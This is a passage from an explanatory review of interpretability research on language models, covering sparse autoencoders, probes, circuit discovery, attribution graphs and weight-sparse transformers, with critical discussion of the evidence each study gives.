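One remedy is to stop forcing dense content through a sparse code. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (Deng, Jin and colleagues, ICML 2026) adds a second path to an SAE, which passes the activation through a small number of directions with no sparsity constraint and leaves the rest to the SAE. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a path with 24 directions, about 1% of the layer's dimensions, cut the number of dense latents by up to 84%. At the same L0, it also made latents better at identifying concepts and at affecting one concept without disturbing others.

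Deng and colleagues then removed the contents of the channel from the model's activations, which raised its next-token loss to 7.5 times the normal value. Deleting something that large could disrupt a network even if the network made no special use of it, so they also compared the effect of deleting the 24 largest principal components. Those directions are almost the same geometrically, but deleting them raised the loss to only 2.8 times normal. The channel seems to contain something that the network depends on and that principal component analysis partly misses.

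The experiment also shows how an ordinary SAE can mislead researchers about such content. A simple test of whether activations reveal the subject of an exam question scored 98.7%. Deleting the 2,048 sparse latents most aligned with subjects hardly changed the score, but deleting the contents of the channel reduced it to chance. A researcher with only the sparse latents could have deleted them and concluded that the model's knowledge of the subject was gone.

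This is the clearest evidence that sparsity is the wrong assumption for part of an activation. That part is dense, meaning it is present on most tokens, and low-dimensional, occupying 24 directions. The finding is narrow, since it comes from one layer of one fairly small model. The experiment also supports the sparsity assumption for the rest of the activation, which became easier to describe sparsely once the dense part had its own channel.

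### Do SAEs find reasoning?

Dense latents concern structure that is present everywhere, but complicated behaviours that can take many forms raise a different problem. Several papers have claimed to find SAE latents for reasoning by looking for those more active on worked solutions than on other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these latents detect words that reasoning models use a lot, such as "wait" and "let's".

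They begin with an argument that sparsity favours such cues. Suppose that reasoning produces an activation with two parts. One is a cue of strength 1 along a single direction. The other has a total length of about 1, but it is spread over many directions and varies with how the reasoning is worded. Suppose too that the dictionary already contains all the right directions, at right angles to one another. With an L1 penalty weight of 0.4, the best code moves every coefficient 0.2 closer to zero and sets the ones smaller than that to exactly zero. The cue survives with a strength of 0.8. What happens to the other part depends on how many directions it covers:

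- If it is spread over 10 directions, about a third of its squared length survives.
- If it is spread over 100 directions, each coefficient is typically about 0.1, and only about 1% survives.

Ma and colleagues prove that the surviving share falls exponentially with the number of directions, and prove a similar result for TopK. Unlike the failures on artificial data, this one happens even with a perfect dictionary, so better training wouldn't fix it. But a wide SAE doesn't have to use these directions. It could have a separate latent for each common way of wording an argument. No single latent would then represent reasoning, though the SAE as a whole still would. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a model of how SAEs train.

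The experiments used the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each latent, a few of the words or phrases that most activated it were inserted into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active. These figures somewhat favour the hypothesis, because they include small effects and count the most effective of several ways of inserting the words. For the main models, between 23% and 66% of the latents showed large effects.

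Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the latents that passed this test. They used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to propose what each latent detected and write counterexamples. These were meant to be either text without reasoning that activated the latent to at least half its maximum, or paraphrases of real reasoning that barely activated it. Gemini classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", or to the formal tone of textbook problems.

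This is good evidence against the claims about individual latents, but weaker evidence against SAEs or sparsity in general, because an adversary with ten attempts can fool many detectors. It would help to know whether the same adversary can fool a plain classifier trained to recognise reasoning. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread across many latents. A sparse dictionary could still be valid in that case, but it would be much less useful, because a person would have to read many latents together to see whether a model was reasoning.

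### How far two dictionaries agree

Two SAEs trained on the same network often find different features, though they should find roughly the same ones if the network has a definite set of sparse features. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the latents recur when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed. Frequent latents with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. Since differences between seeds can be larger than differences between SAE designs, some published comparisons of designs may reflect luck.

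More data helps, but slowly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. They paired up the latents of the two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions and the two decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. These are the percentages for Gemma-2-2B:

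| Training activations | BatchTopK, latents shared with reference | Standard SAE, latents shared with reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

With 5 million activations, reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's, even though 98% of the BatchTopK latents had no close match. The gap between reconstruction and recovery that Korznikov and colleagues found on artificial data therefore also appears in a real model.

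Looser matches can be meaningless. With 5 million activations, two thirds of the BatchTopK latents had a counterpart in the reference dictionary that was the best match for both encoder and decoder. But in one such pair, from a standard SAE and with middling similarity, one latent responded to medical terms and the other to mathematics and code.

Even the strict figures may be too high. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matching latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same random values. Korznikov and colleagues found that most latents of one JumpReLU SAE stayed close to their starting directions for the first 10% of training. By then, the SAE already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. If this is typical, some of the agreement comes from a shared starting point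 rather than from the network.

Instability has two possible causes. Training may stop at one of many imperfect solutions even though a correct dictionary exists. Alternatively, the network may have no preferred directions in some part of its activations, which would make every dictionary for that part arbitrary. For example, if points form a round cloud in a plane, any pair of axes describes them equally well.

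There is some evidence for the second cause. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that reappear with every seed. We would expect a stable subspace with unstable axes if the content were low-dimensional but not sparse in any particular basis. People could still study such a subspace as a whole, but naming its individual latents would be a mistake.

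### SAEs against plain probes

For many practical purposes, an imperfect dictionary would be good enough if it helped people detect things. The obvious alternative is a linear probe, which is trained on activations with labels such as "harmful request" or "harmless request" and learns the one direction that best separates them. A probe gives weight to every entry of the activation, so it doesn't rely on sparsity in any basis, only on a single direction being enough to separate the labels.

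An SAE should have an advantage when labels are scarce. If a concept corresponds to a few latents, a classifier that uses only those latents has much less to learn, for the same reason that sparsity reduces the number of comparisons needed to train a reward model. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification datasets, including conditions with few labels, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. SAE-based probes did better than ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement over those methods alone.

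Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025, in a post on negative results for SAEs. A plain linear probe detected harmful intent in users' requests almost perfectly, even on kinds of request that weren't in its training data. A probe on a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse than the plain probe on unfamiliar ones. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

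These results are stronger evidence against existing SAEs than against sparsity. An SAE-based probe can't use information in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and absorption stops some latents from firing on inputs where they should. A probe that used a perfect dictionary might do better. But the results do show that assuming sparsity in the SAE basis hasn't helped probes, even with few labels, where it should help most.

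Barez and colleagues suggest that supervised methods such as probes may be more reliable when researchers know which concept they are looking for. In a position paper, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue more broadly that the negative results on SAEs concern acting on known concepts, and that SAEs remain useful for discovering unknown ones. A probe can't discover concepts, because someone has to choose the concept before labelling the examples. With an SAE, a researcher can list the latents that differ most between two large collections of text and find a difference that nobody had thought to look for. Researchers have used SAEs this way on preference data.

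Discovery requires less of the dictionary. The latents needn't be the network's own features or stay the same across training runs, because they only have to suggest hypotheses that people can test on new text without the SAE. A false lead wastes some time, but a concept missing from the dictionary never becomes a hypothesis. An auditor who searched a model's latents for signs of deception and found none would have learned little, because deception may be rare, and the features missing from the dictionaries in Korznikov and colleagues' tests were mostly rare ones.

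## Ablation experiments: how many parts of a network a behaviour needs

Even a perfect dictionary would list only what a network represents, not which parts produce a behaviour. To find those parts, researchers remove some of the network and check whether the behaviour remains. The number of parts they find depends heavily on how much of the behaviour must remain and on what replaces the removed parts.

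### How researchers find a circuit

One prompt for the John-and-Mary task is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the right answer is "Mary". Researchers measure preference with the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Comparing this prompt with one in which the names are swapped separates the choice of name from everything else the model does, such as recognising that a name should come next.

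The next step is to score every edge. The direct way is to run the model on the original prompt, replace one edge's value with its value from the contrasting prompt, and measure how much the logit difference changes. The usual graph of GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, so doing this for 200 prompts would take about 6.5 million runs.

Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the scores at once. Suppose swapping the names changes a component's output by (2, −1), and the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the next component's input is (0.3, 0.1). The edge's estimated score is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Because gradients give accurate estimates only for small changes, a common variant called EAP-IG averages them over several points between the two prompts.

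Researchers then keep the k edges with the largest scores and give every other edge its value from the contrasting prompt. They measure the resulting circuit's faithfulness, which is 0 when every edge is replaced and 1 for the full model. This percentage can overstate how much of the model's preference the circuit keeps. If swapping the names exactly reverses the model's preference, a circuit with 50% faithfulness has no preference between the names, and one with 85% has only 70% of the full model's preference.

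### How the count grows with faithfulness

Elimadi applied this procedure to the two versions of GPT-2 Small described earlier, each with another billion tokens of training, one ordinary and one adversarial. These are the smallest tested circuits that reached each level of faithfulness:

| Faithfulness | Ordinary training, edges | Share of all edges | Adversarial training, edges |
|---|---|---|---|
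| 70% | 512 | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 3.1% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 12% | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 49% | 2,000 |

The counts are upper limits. Elimadi tested only 16 sizes, with none between 8,000 and 16,000 edges, so a circuit slightly larger than 8,000 edges might already reach 95%. Ranking edges by their individual scores also doesn't guarantee finding the smallest circuit.

For the ordinary model, faithfulness rose from 73% with 512 edges to 87% with 1,000, but reached only 91% with 8,000. This looks like a modest number of important edges and a long tail of edges with small effects, similar to the continuous range of effects that Gelman expects in social science. We can leave the tail out of a rough account of the behaviour, but we can't ignore it if we want to rule out a rare failure, because the failure might depend on it.

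Adding edges sometimes made a circuit worse. In the adversarially trained model, for example, faithfulness fell from 97% to 92% when the circuit grew from 2,000 edges to 4,000. Every circuit of 64 edges or fewer scored below zero, meaning it did worse than the network with everything replaced. Elimadi suggests that ranking edges by absolute score lets in some that work against the right answer.

A network can do the task without the long tail. The adversarially trained model chose the right name as often as the ordinary model but needed only 2,000 edges for 95% faithfulness. Three other adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's checks needed the same number, as did one trained on a different body of text. How a network is trained therefore affects how sparse its circuits are, and training networks to have mostly zero weights is based on the same idea.

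The number of edges needed also varies a lot between tasks. When the task was to complete a date range with a year later than its start, both models reached 88% faithfulness with 128 edges. The ordinary model still needed 8,000 edges to reach 95%, so here too there was a long tail of edges that each contributed a little.

### Small circuits in larger models

Arora and colleagues found a much smaller circuit in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts were sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should be followed by "have" rather than "has". About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, or fewer than one in 2,000, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

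Part of the improvement, the hundredfold difference described earlier, came from using neurons instead of the MLP layers' outputs. The rest came from a better scoring method called RelP, which treats the network's nonlinear operations as linear when it computes gradients. With the older method, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents, but RelP closed the gap. Some of the density that earlier researchers saw in neurons therefore came from the methods they used.

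The figure of 200 counts only MLP neurons, and the attention heads run as normal. The prompts follow only four sentence templates. A circuit for subject–verb agreement in ordinary prose could well be larger.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) examines how models judge texts, which sounds like a more complicated behaviour. Five language models gave ratings from 1 to 5 on five tasks, including grammar, the similarity of two sentences and the quality of chatbot answers. The researchers started from a run on a prompt that deserved a different rating, then restored edges from the original prompt, highest-scoring first. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference in rating. Restoring the same number of random edges recovered almost nothing.

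In one case, restoring five edges was enough, though judging a chatbot's answer may take many more. Restoring an edge puts back the signal that its sender computed on the original prompt, including everything that earlier layers contributed. A few edges late in the network can therefore carry the result of a computation that used thousands. The scores are also medians, so the circuit can fail on many individual prompts.

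Two of the four exceptions were in Gemma-3-12B, where recovery stayed near zero on chatbot answers and on restaurant and shop reviews. The other two were in Llama-3.1-8B, where recovery climbed slowly on a test of logical entailment, and on reviews rose part of the way and then fell. The experiment doesn't show whether these judgements are spread over many edges or the scoring method failed to find the right ones.

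The number of edges in a circuit can depend as much on what researchers put in place of the removed edges as on the task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran a method called ACDC on the task with Mary and John. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a fixed threshold. At the same threshold, the circuits averaged about 350 edges when the removed edges carried values from the contrasting prompt, and about 2,200 when those values were replaced with zeros. Values from the contrasting prompt still carry the information that the sentence is about two people and a gift, so the circuit has to supply only the choice of name, whereas with zeros it has to supply everything.

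### Two circuits for the same behaviour

Researchers often write about "the" circuit for a behaviour, as if repeated searches would find roughly the same parts. Chen and colleagues tested this by searching GPT-2 Small for one circuit and then for a second, penalising the reuse of edges from the first. Their main method learns which edges to keep and sets all others to zero.

The first circuit had 1,158 edges and the second had 1,289. Both chose the right name on every test prompt, but they shared only 96 edges. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The same procedure found pairs of circuits with little overlap on eight other benchmark tasks.

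Perfect accuracy is a weaker requirement than high faithfulness. If the full model prefers "Mary" by 4 and a circuit prefers it by only 0.1, the circuit still gets the answer right. This weaker requirement may partly explain why searches can find different circuits. Chen and colleagues report evidence for this from another search method, Edge Pruning. Circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token averaged about 500 edges, 226 of which appeared in every run. Circuits that only had to get the task right averaged 320 edges, 35 of which appeared in every run.

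Chen and colleagues argue that each circuit can support the task by itself and that neither is just a backup. But removing the first circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, about chance, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. So the second circuit can't take over when the first is removed, either because it needs the 96 edges they share or because other edges interfere with it once the first is gone.

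### A core of three edges

Chen and colleagues also repeated the search 20 times. The circuits averaged about 930 edges, and only 11 edges appeared in all 20. They take the small overlap as evidence against a common core, but 20 unrelated circuits of this size would almost certainly share no edges. Using only those 11 edges, the network chose the right name more than 90% of the time.

Three of these edges were enough for 87%. They form a single path from the input, through the first MLP layer and one attention head near the end of the network, to the output. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found in *Copy Suppression* that this head's main job is to make words that have already appeared less likely. The path includes the input that determines what the head copies or suppresses, but not the inputs that determine which positions it attends to, so the head presumably averages over the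 whole prompt. John appears twice and Mary once, which would make "John" less likely than "Mary". If this is right, the three edges solve the task by counting names, and they would fail on any sentence where counting gives the wrong answer.

Removing any one of the three edges from the full model hardly changed its accuracy, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues removed all three from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52%. When they banned the three edges from a new search, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They then split the prompts into those that mention the indirect object first and those that mention it second. For each half, the search found accurate circuits without the three edges, so they conclude that no edge is indispensable.

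That conclusion goes too far for the original task, because splitting the prompts made the task easier. If the right answer is always the first name in the sentence, a circuit can succeed by copying that name, without using information about who gave what to whom. The new circuits may therefore do something different from the old ones.

### A theorem about matching circuits

Chen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why different circuits can do the same job. It assumes that each part of the network makes a roughly fixed contribution to the output and that these contributions sum. There are so many ways to choose parts that two quite different selections must have almost the same total. If the model's answer also scores clearly higher than the alternatives, the small difference between the totals doesn't change the answer.

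This argument needs more possible circuits than distinguishable combinations of outputs. In the form used in the proof, GPT-2 Small has 156 removable parts, which allow at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. With 200 prompts and two distinguishable outputs for each, there are 2²⁰⁰ combinations of outputs, so the counting argument doesn't guarantee a match. Treating all 32,491 edges as removable gives enough circuits, but counting still shows only that two circuits match each other, and two useless circuits can do that. The theorem needs a separate assumption that the circuits stay close to the full model. The searches are therefore much better evidence than the theorem is that a behaviour can have several circuits.

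### Circuits that mix mechanisms

A faithful circuit can also contain more than one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks and searched for a single circuit. One task was addition. The other was entity binding, in which a prompt lists objects in boxes and the model must name the object in a given box. Each circuit contained the top 5% of edges in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

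| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found on the mixed prompts did at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. A researcher could not have told from the circuit's faithfulness that it combined two mechanisms.

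Rai and colleagues suspected that the same thing happens within tasks that researchers treat as one. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two, or with single letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant in three models and checked whether it stayed faithful on related variants. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions, 86 in only one direction and 7 in neither. For the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 Small, none of the seven pairs had circuits that transferred both ways.

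Some of the losses were large. On entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret, because one mechanism could include the other or the two could partly overlap. But a researcher who finds a circuit for deception in one kind of conversation can't assume it covers other kinds.

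These results also make the edge counts harder to interpret. A circuit for a whole dataset may have to include the edges for several mechanisms, so it can be much larger than the circuit the model uses on any one prompt. Rai and colleagues tried to separate mechanisms by grouping prompts with similar edge scores before searching for circuits. The grouping mostly separated the variants in all seven of the clearest cases, but for the other pairs the resulting circuits were not consistently better separated than those from random groups.

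### Is a circuit specific to its task?

If a circuit describes how a model does a particular task, removing it should damage that task more than others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition, the task with Mary and John and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top 10% of the model's parts. They defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of these lists. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP layers as the parts, and once with individual neurons:

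| Measure | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one prompt's list that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 89% | 4% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large components were stable across prompts, but removing one hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on its own task. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task but covered very little of what the model used on any one prompt. The contrast was similar with a second scoring method and with SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B, which behaved much like neurons.

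In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components that belonged to the circuits of all six tasks were MLP layers. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can both depend on it while using different parts of it. A circuit of ten components may also look sparse only because each component is large.

The neuron results are consistent with a model using different small sets of neurons on different prompts, which would make the task dense even if every prompt were sparse. They don't establish this, because Li and Subramani fixed the size of each list at 10%, which is about 23,000 neurons even in their smallest model. Noise in the scores would also make the lists disagree. For the same task, the two scoring methods produced component circuits that shared only 23% of their combined parts. Circuits for two different tasks, both found with EAP-IG, shared 56%.

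Feldhus and colleagues set to zero the components that a model used for both ratings and yes-or-no verdicts. In four of the five models, removing these judge circuits generally lowered scores on tests of factual knowledge less than removing an equal number of random components, so the circuits were more specific in that respect. The drop could still be severe. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48% without the judge circuit, and to 20% when random components were removed. In Gemma-3-12B, it fell from 79% to 18% without the judge circuit, compared with 56% for random components, so that model's judging and medical knowledge seem to depend on the same parts.

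### Many circuits, one mechanism

Different sets of edges may perform the same computation. If a network sends the same information along several routes, a search may keep one route on one run and another on the next, depending on tiny differences in their scores. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model receives a sequence of unrelated words, followed by the start of the same sequence, and has to continue it. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, added a fifth condition that mixed the bands, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

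The circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, only 15% of the edges the searches selected appeared in every condition, and circuits for rare words were larger. But two searches within the same band also selected different edges. Across the five models, circuits from the same band shared 39% to 80% of their combined edges, and circuits from different bands shared 37% to 76%.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the extra edges do by starting with the edges common to all five conditions and adding those that had appeared in only one. The added edges improved performance in the other conditions 81–97% as much as in their own. If edges found only with rare words specifically handled rare words, they should have helped little with common ones. In every model except the smallest, the edges that appeared in most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping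 internal states between bands also worked, which suggests that the circuits carry the same information.

A test that never finds differences would give the same result, so they also trained small networks to follow two different rules depending on a cue. The test detected the difference between the two mechanisms, which makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing. It could still miss small differences, or differences within a single component.

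They also found that many studies overstate how good a circuit is by keeping every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, not just the connections that the search selected. The circuit being tested is then much denser than the published edge count suggests. This practice raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

This reply makes low overlap weaker evidence that two circuits use different mechanisms. That applies to the paired circuits Chen and colleagues studied, which shared many more components than edges. It doesn't explain the transfer failures that Rai and colleagues found. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the structure of the problem unchanged, whereas adding a third person or asking about the eighth object may require a different computation. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts gives much better evidence of whether they use the same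 mechanism than counting the edges they share.

### Attribution graphs in a deployed model

Attribution graphs avoid mixing mechanisms from different prompts by describing one prompt at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a publicly released Anthropic model. They replaced its MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE. Each latent reads the network's state at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. The transcoder had 30 million latents, but only a tiny fraction were active on any token. The nodes of the graph are the active latents, the words of the prompt and the likely outputs, and each edge shows how much one node directly contributes to another.

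For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph contained a path from latents for Dallas to latents for Texas and then to the answer, Austin. Lindsey and colleagues tested this path by replacing the Texas latents with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The full graph for a prompt is too large to read, so researchers prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method, reports that pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so researchers group related latents by hand into a readable diagram that is much sparser than the graph it summarises.

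Like an SAE, the transcoder leaves part of the activation unexplained. The graph includes this remainder as error nodes, which make the totals match the real model on that prompt. Error nodes can affect the output, but they have no incoming edges, so nobody can trace what produced them. The method also fixes each attention head's pattern at its values from the original run, so a graph can show what information a head moved, but not why it attended to those positions.

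Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those successes capture only a small part of what the model does. A graph can be unreadable because the computation is spread over many parts, because the transcoder is poor, or because the important step was determining which tokens an attention head attends to. So the result doesn't mean that a quarter of behaviours are sparse.

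Arora and colleagues reproduced the example of cities, states and capitals in Llama 3.1 8B using neurons instead of transcoder latents. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as mapping a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. Neurons are part of the model, so this approach doesn't need a transcoder to approximate them. But RelP also holds attention patterns fixed when computing scores, so it has the same difficulty explaining which tokens a head attends to.

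## Training networks to be sparse

Researchers can force a network to be sparse during training instead of assuming that it will be. In Elimadi's experiments, adversarial training shrank some circuits as a side effect, but other researchers have made sparsity an explicit constraint.

Leo Gao of OpenAI distinguishes three such constraints in a post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity makes each feature active only occasionally, as in an SAE. Circuit sparsity leaves most features unconnected to most others. Weight sparsity sets most of the network's weights (the numbers on its connections) to zero, which guarantees circuit sparsity if we treat the network's own neurons and channels as the features.

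### Holding most weights at zero

OpenAI announced its weight-sparse language models in November 2025. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) proposes that a network may be easier to understand if it has many more neurons but only a few dozen connections for each. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives the details.

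After each ordinary training step, the method keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough. The share of weights kept falls steadily over the first half of training, from all of them to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The method also limits activations mildly, allowing up to a quarter of the values at each point to be non-zero.

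Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels. The residual stream is the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. The models are trained on Python programs written by OpenAI's GPT-4 models and tested on 20 simple tasks that require choosing between two possible next tokens. Examples include closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, choosing whether to close a list with one bracket or two, and tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string.

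To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues learn which nodes they can remove. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a layer's read from or write to one residual channel. They remove a node by fixing it at its average value over the training data. They search for the smallest set of nodes that still reaches a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

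The researchers compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code about equally well, as measured by pretraining loss. At any given target task loss, the sparse model's circuits had, on average across tasks, about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Deleting a circuit's few nodes from the full sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the model depended on those nodes.

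Some of the gap probably comes from how edges are counted. The search removes nodes, and every non-zero weight between two remaining nodes counts as an edge. In a dense model, 20 channels feeding 20 neurons make 400 edges, even if most of those weights hardly matter. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) counted nodes instead, using two-layer models trained on short stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, choosing whether to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark, the advantage was smaller, and one of the three sparse models didn't have it.

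### Circuits that people can read

Some of the circuits are small enough to explain completely. The circuit that closes a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.

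The circuit for closing lists detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text. A later attention head uses a high average to identify a nested list, which needs two closing brackets. Lengthening a nested list should therefore make the model mistake it for a flat one, because two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model makes this mistake, and that dense models of similar ability make it too.

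Each of these explanations took a researcher about a day, and Gao and colleagues chose the tasks because their circuits looked simple. For more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

### Circuits that pruning creates

Drori also found that pruning can produce circuits the model doesn't use. In one experiment, the task counted "is" as the correct next word after "when leo went to the woods," and "when" as correct if the name was a girl's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. Choosing "he" or "she" correctly took about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task needed an only somewhat larger circuit.

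Another task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Every prompt in the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right on 81% of prompts where both names had the same gender, so it must mostly match the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs produced a circuit that did well on the original prompts. Many of those circuits got nearly every same-gender prompt wrong.

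Normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a standard size, makes small circuits easier to find. A circuit with few nodes produces only a weak signal, which the last normalisation step amplifies. When Drori held the normalisation scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. An earlier attempt to impose sparsity had a related problem. It used SoLU, an activation function that Barez and colleagues describe as making neurons compete so that a few dominate. The weaker neurons still carried mixtures of features at low strength, and normalisation later amplified these mixtures.

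These results concern the pruning method more than sparse training. Drori also replaced removed nodes with zeros because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful ones. With averages, the "he" or "she" task needed around 100 nodes. The mistake on long lists is stronger evidence for Gao and colleagues' explanation of that circuit, because they tested it on the full model.

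### What imposed sparsity costs

Among models with the same total number of weights, those with more zeros had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made circuits smaller and improved prediction. Doubling the width quadruples the number of entries in each matrix, so training can place the same number of non-zero weights in more positions, and each neuron has half as many connections on average. Longer training also improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger.

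Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's non-zero weights are scattered. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its block-multiplying units and about 60 trillion on its other units. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

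They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is fewer weights than even GPT-2 Small has. Barez and colleagues write that scaling beyond that size remains challenging.

Making activations sparse may require a smaller increase in model size than making weights sparse. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 five-layer models on children's stories and let only the K most active neurons in each MLP layer fire. According to a formula they fitted to the results, a model with K = 8 needs only about 2.3 times as many neurons as one with K = 64 to reach the same loss. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, with 8 active at a time. For 14 of 15 prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to keep 95% of the probability the model gave to the expected word, and the median was 12. Because the models are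 so small, these results are little evidence of how many extra neurons larger models would need.

Making only part of an existing model sparse may also take less compute. Barez and colleagues report that Draye and colleagues fine-tuned a trained language model so that each attention head attended to only a few tokens, with little loss of performance. This made attribution graphs simpler, but they describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

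Another way to reduce the drawbacks of sparsity is to leave part of the model dense. Gao and colleagues' models include a dense table of 2,048 by 2,048 entries that scores every possible next token from the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise which tokens often follow each other. Although the table is dense, its 4.2 million entries are easy to interpret because each one concerns a single pair of tokens.

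Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, credit Drori with a design that joins a sparse core to a dense output layer. They write that it recovers more capability than fully sparse training. But Drori's post describes neither such a layer nor that comparison, so there is little evidence for the claim yet. Combining sparse and dense parts is plausible, since Deng and colleagues found that a small dense channel made the rest of an activation easier to describe sparsely. However, a circuit in the core would not explain what the output layer computes.

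### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do other things in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tried to explain single weights across all of a model's text. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. One rule was "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

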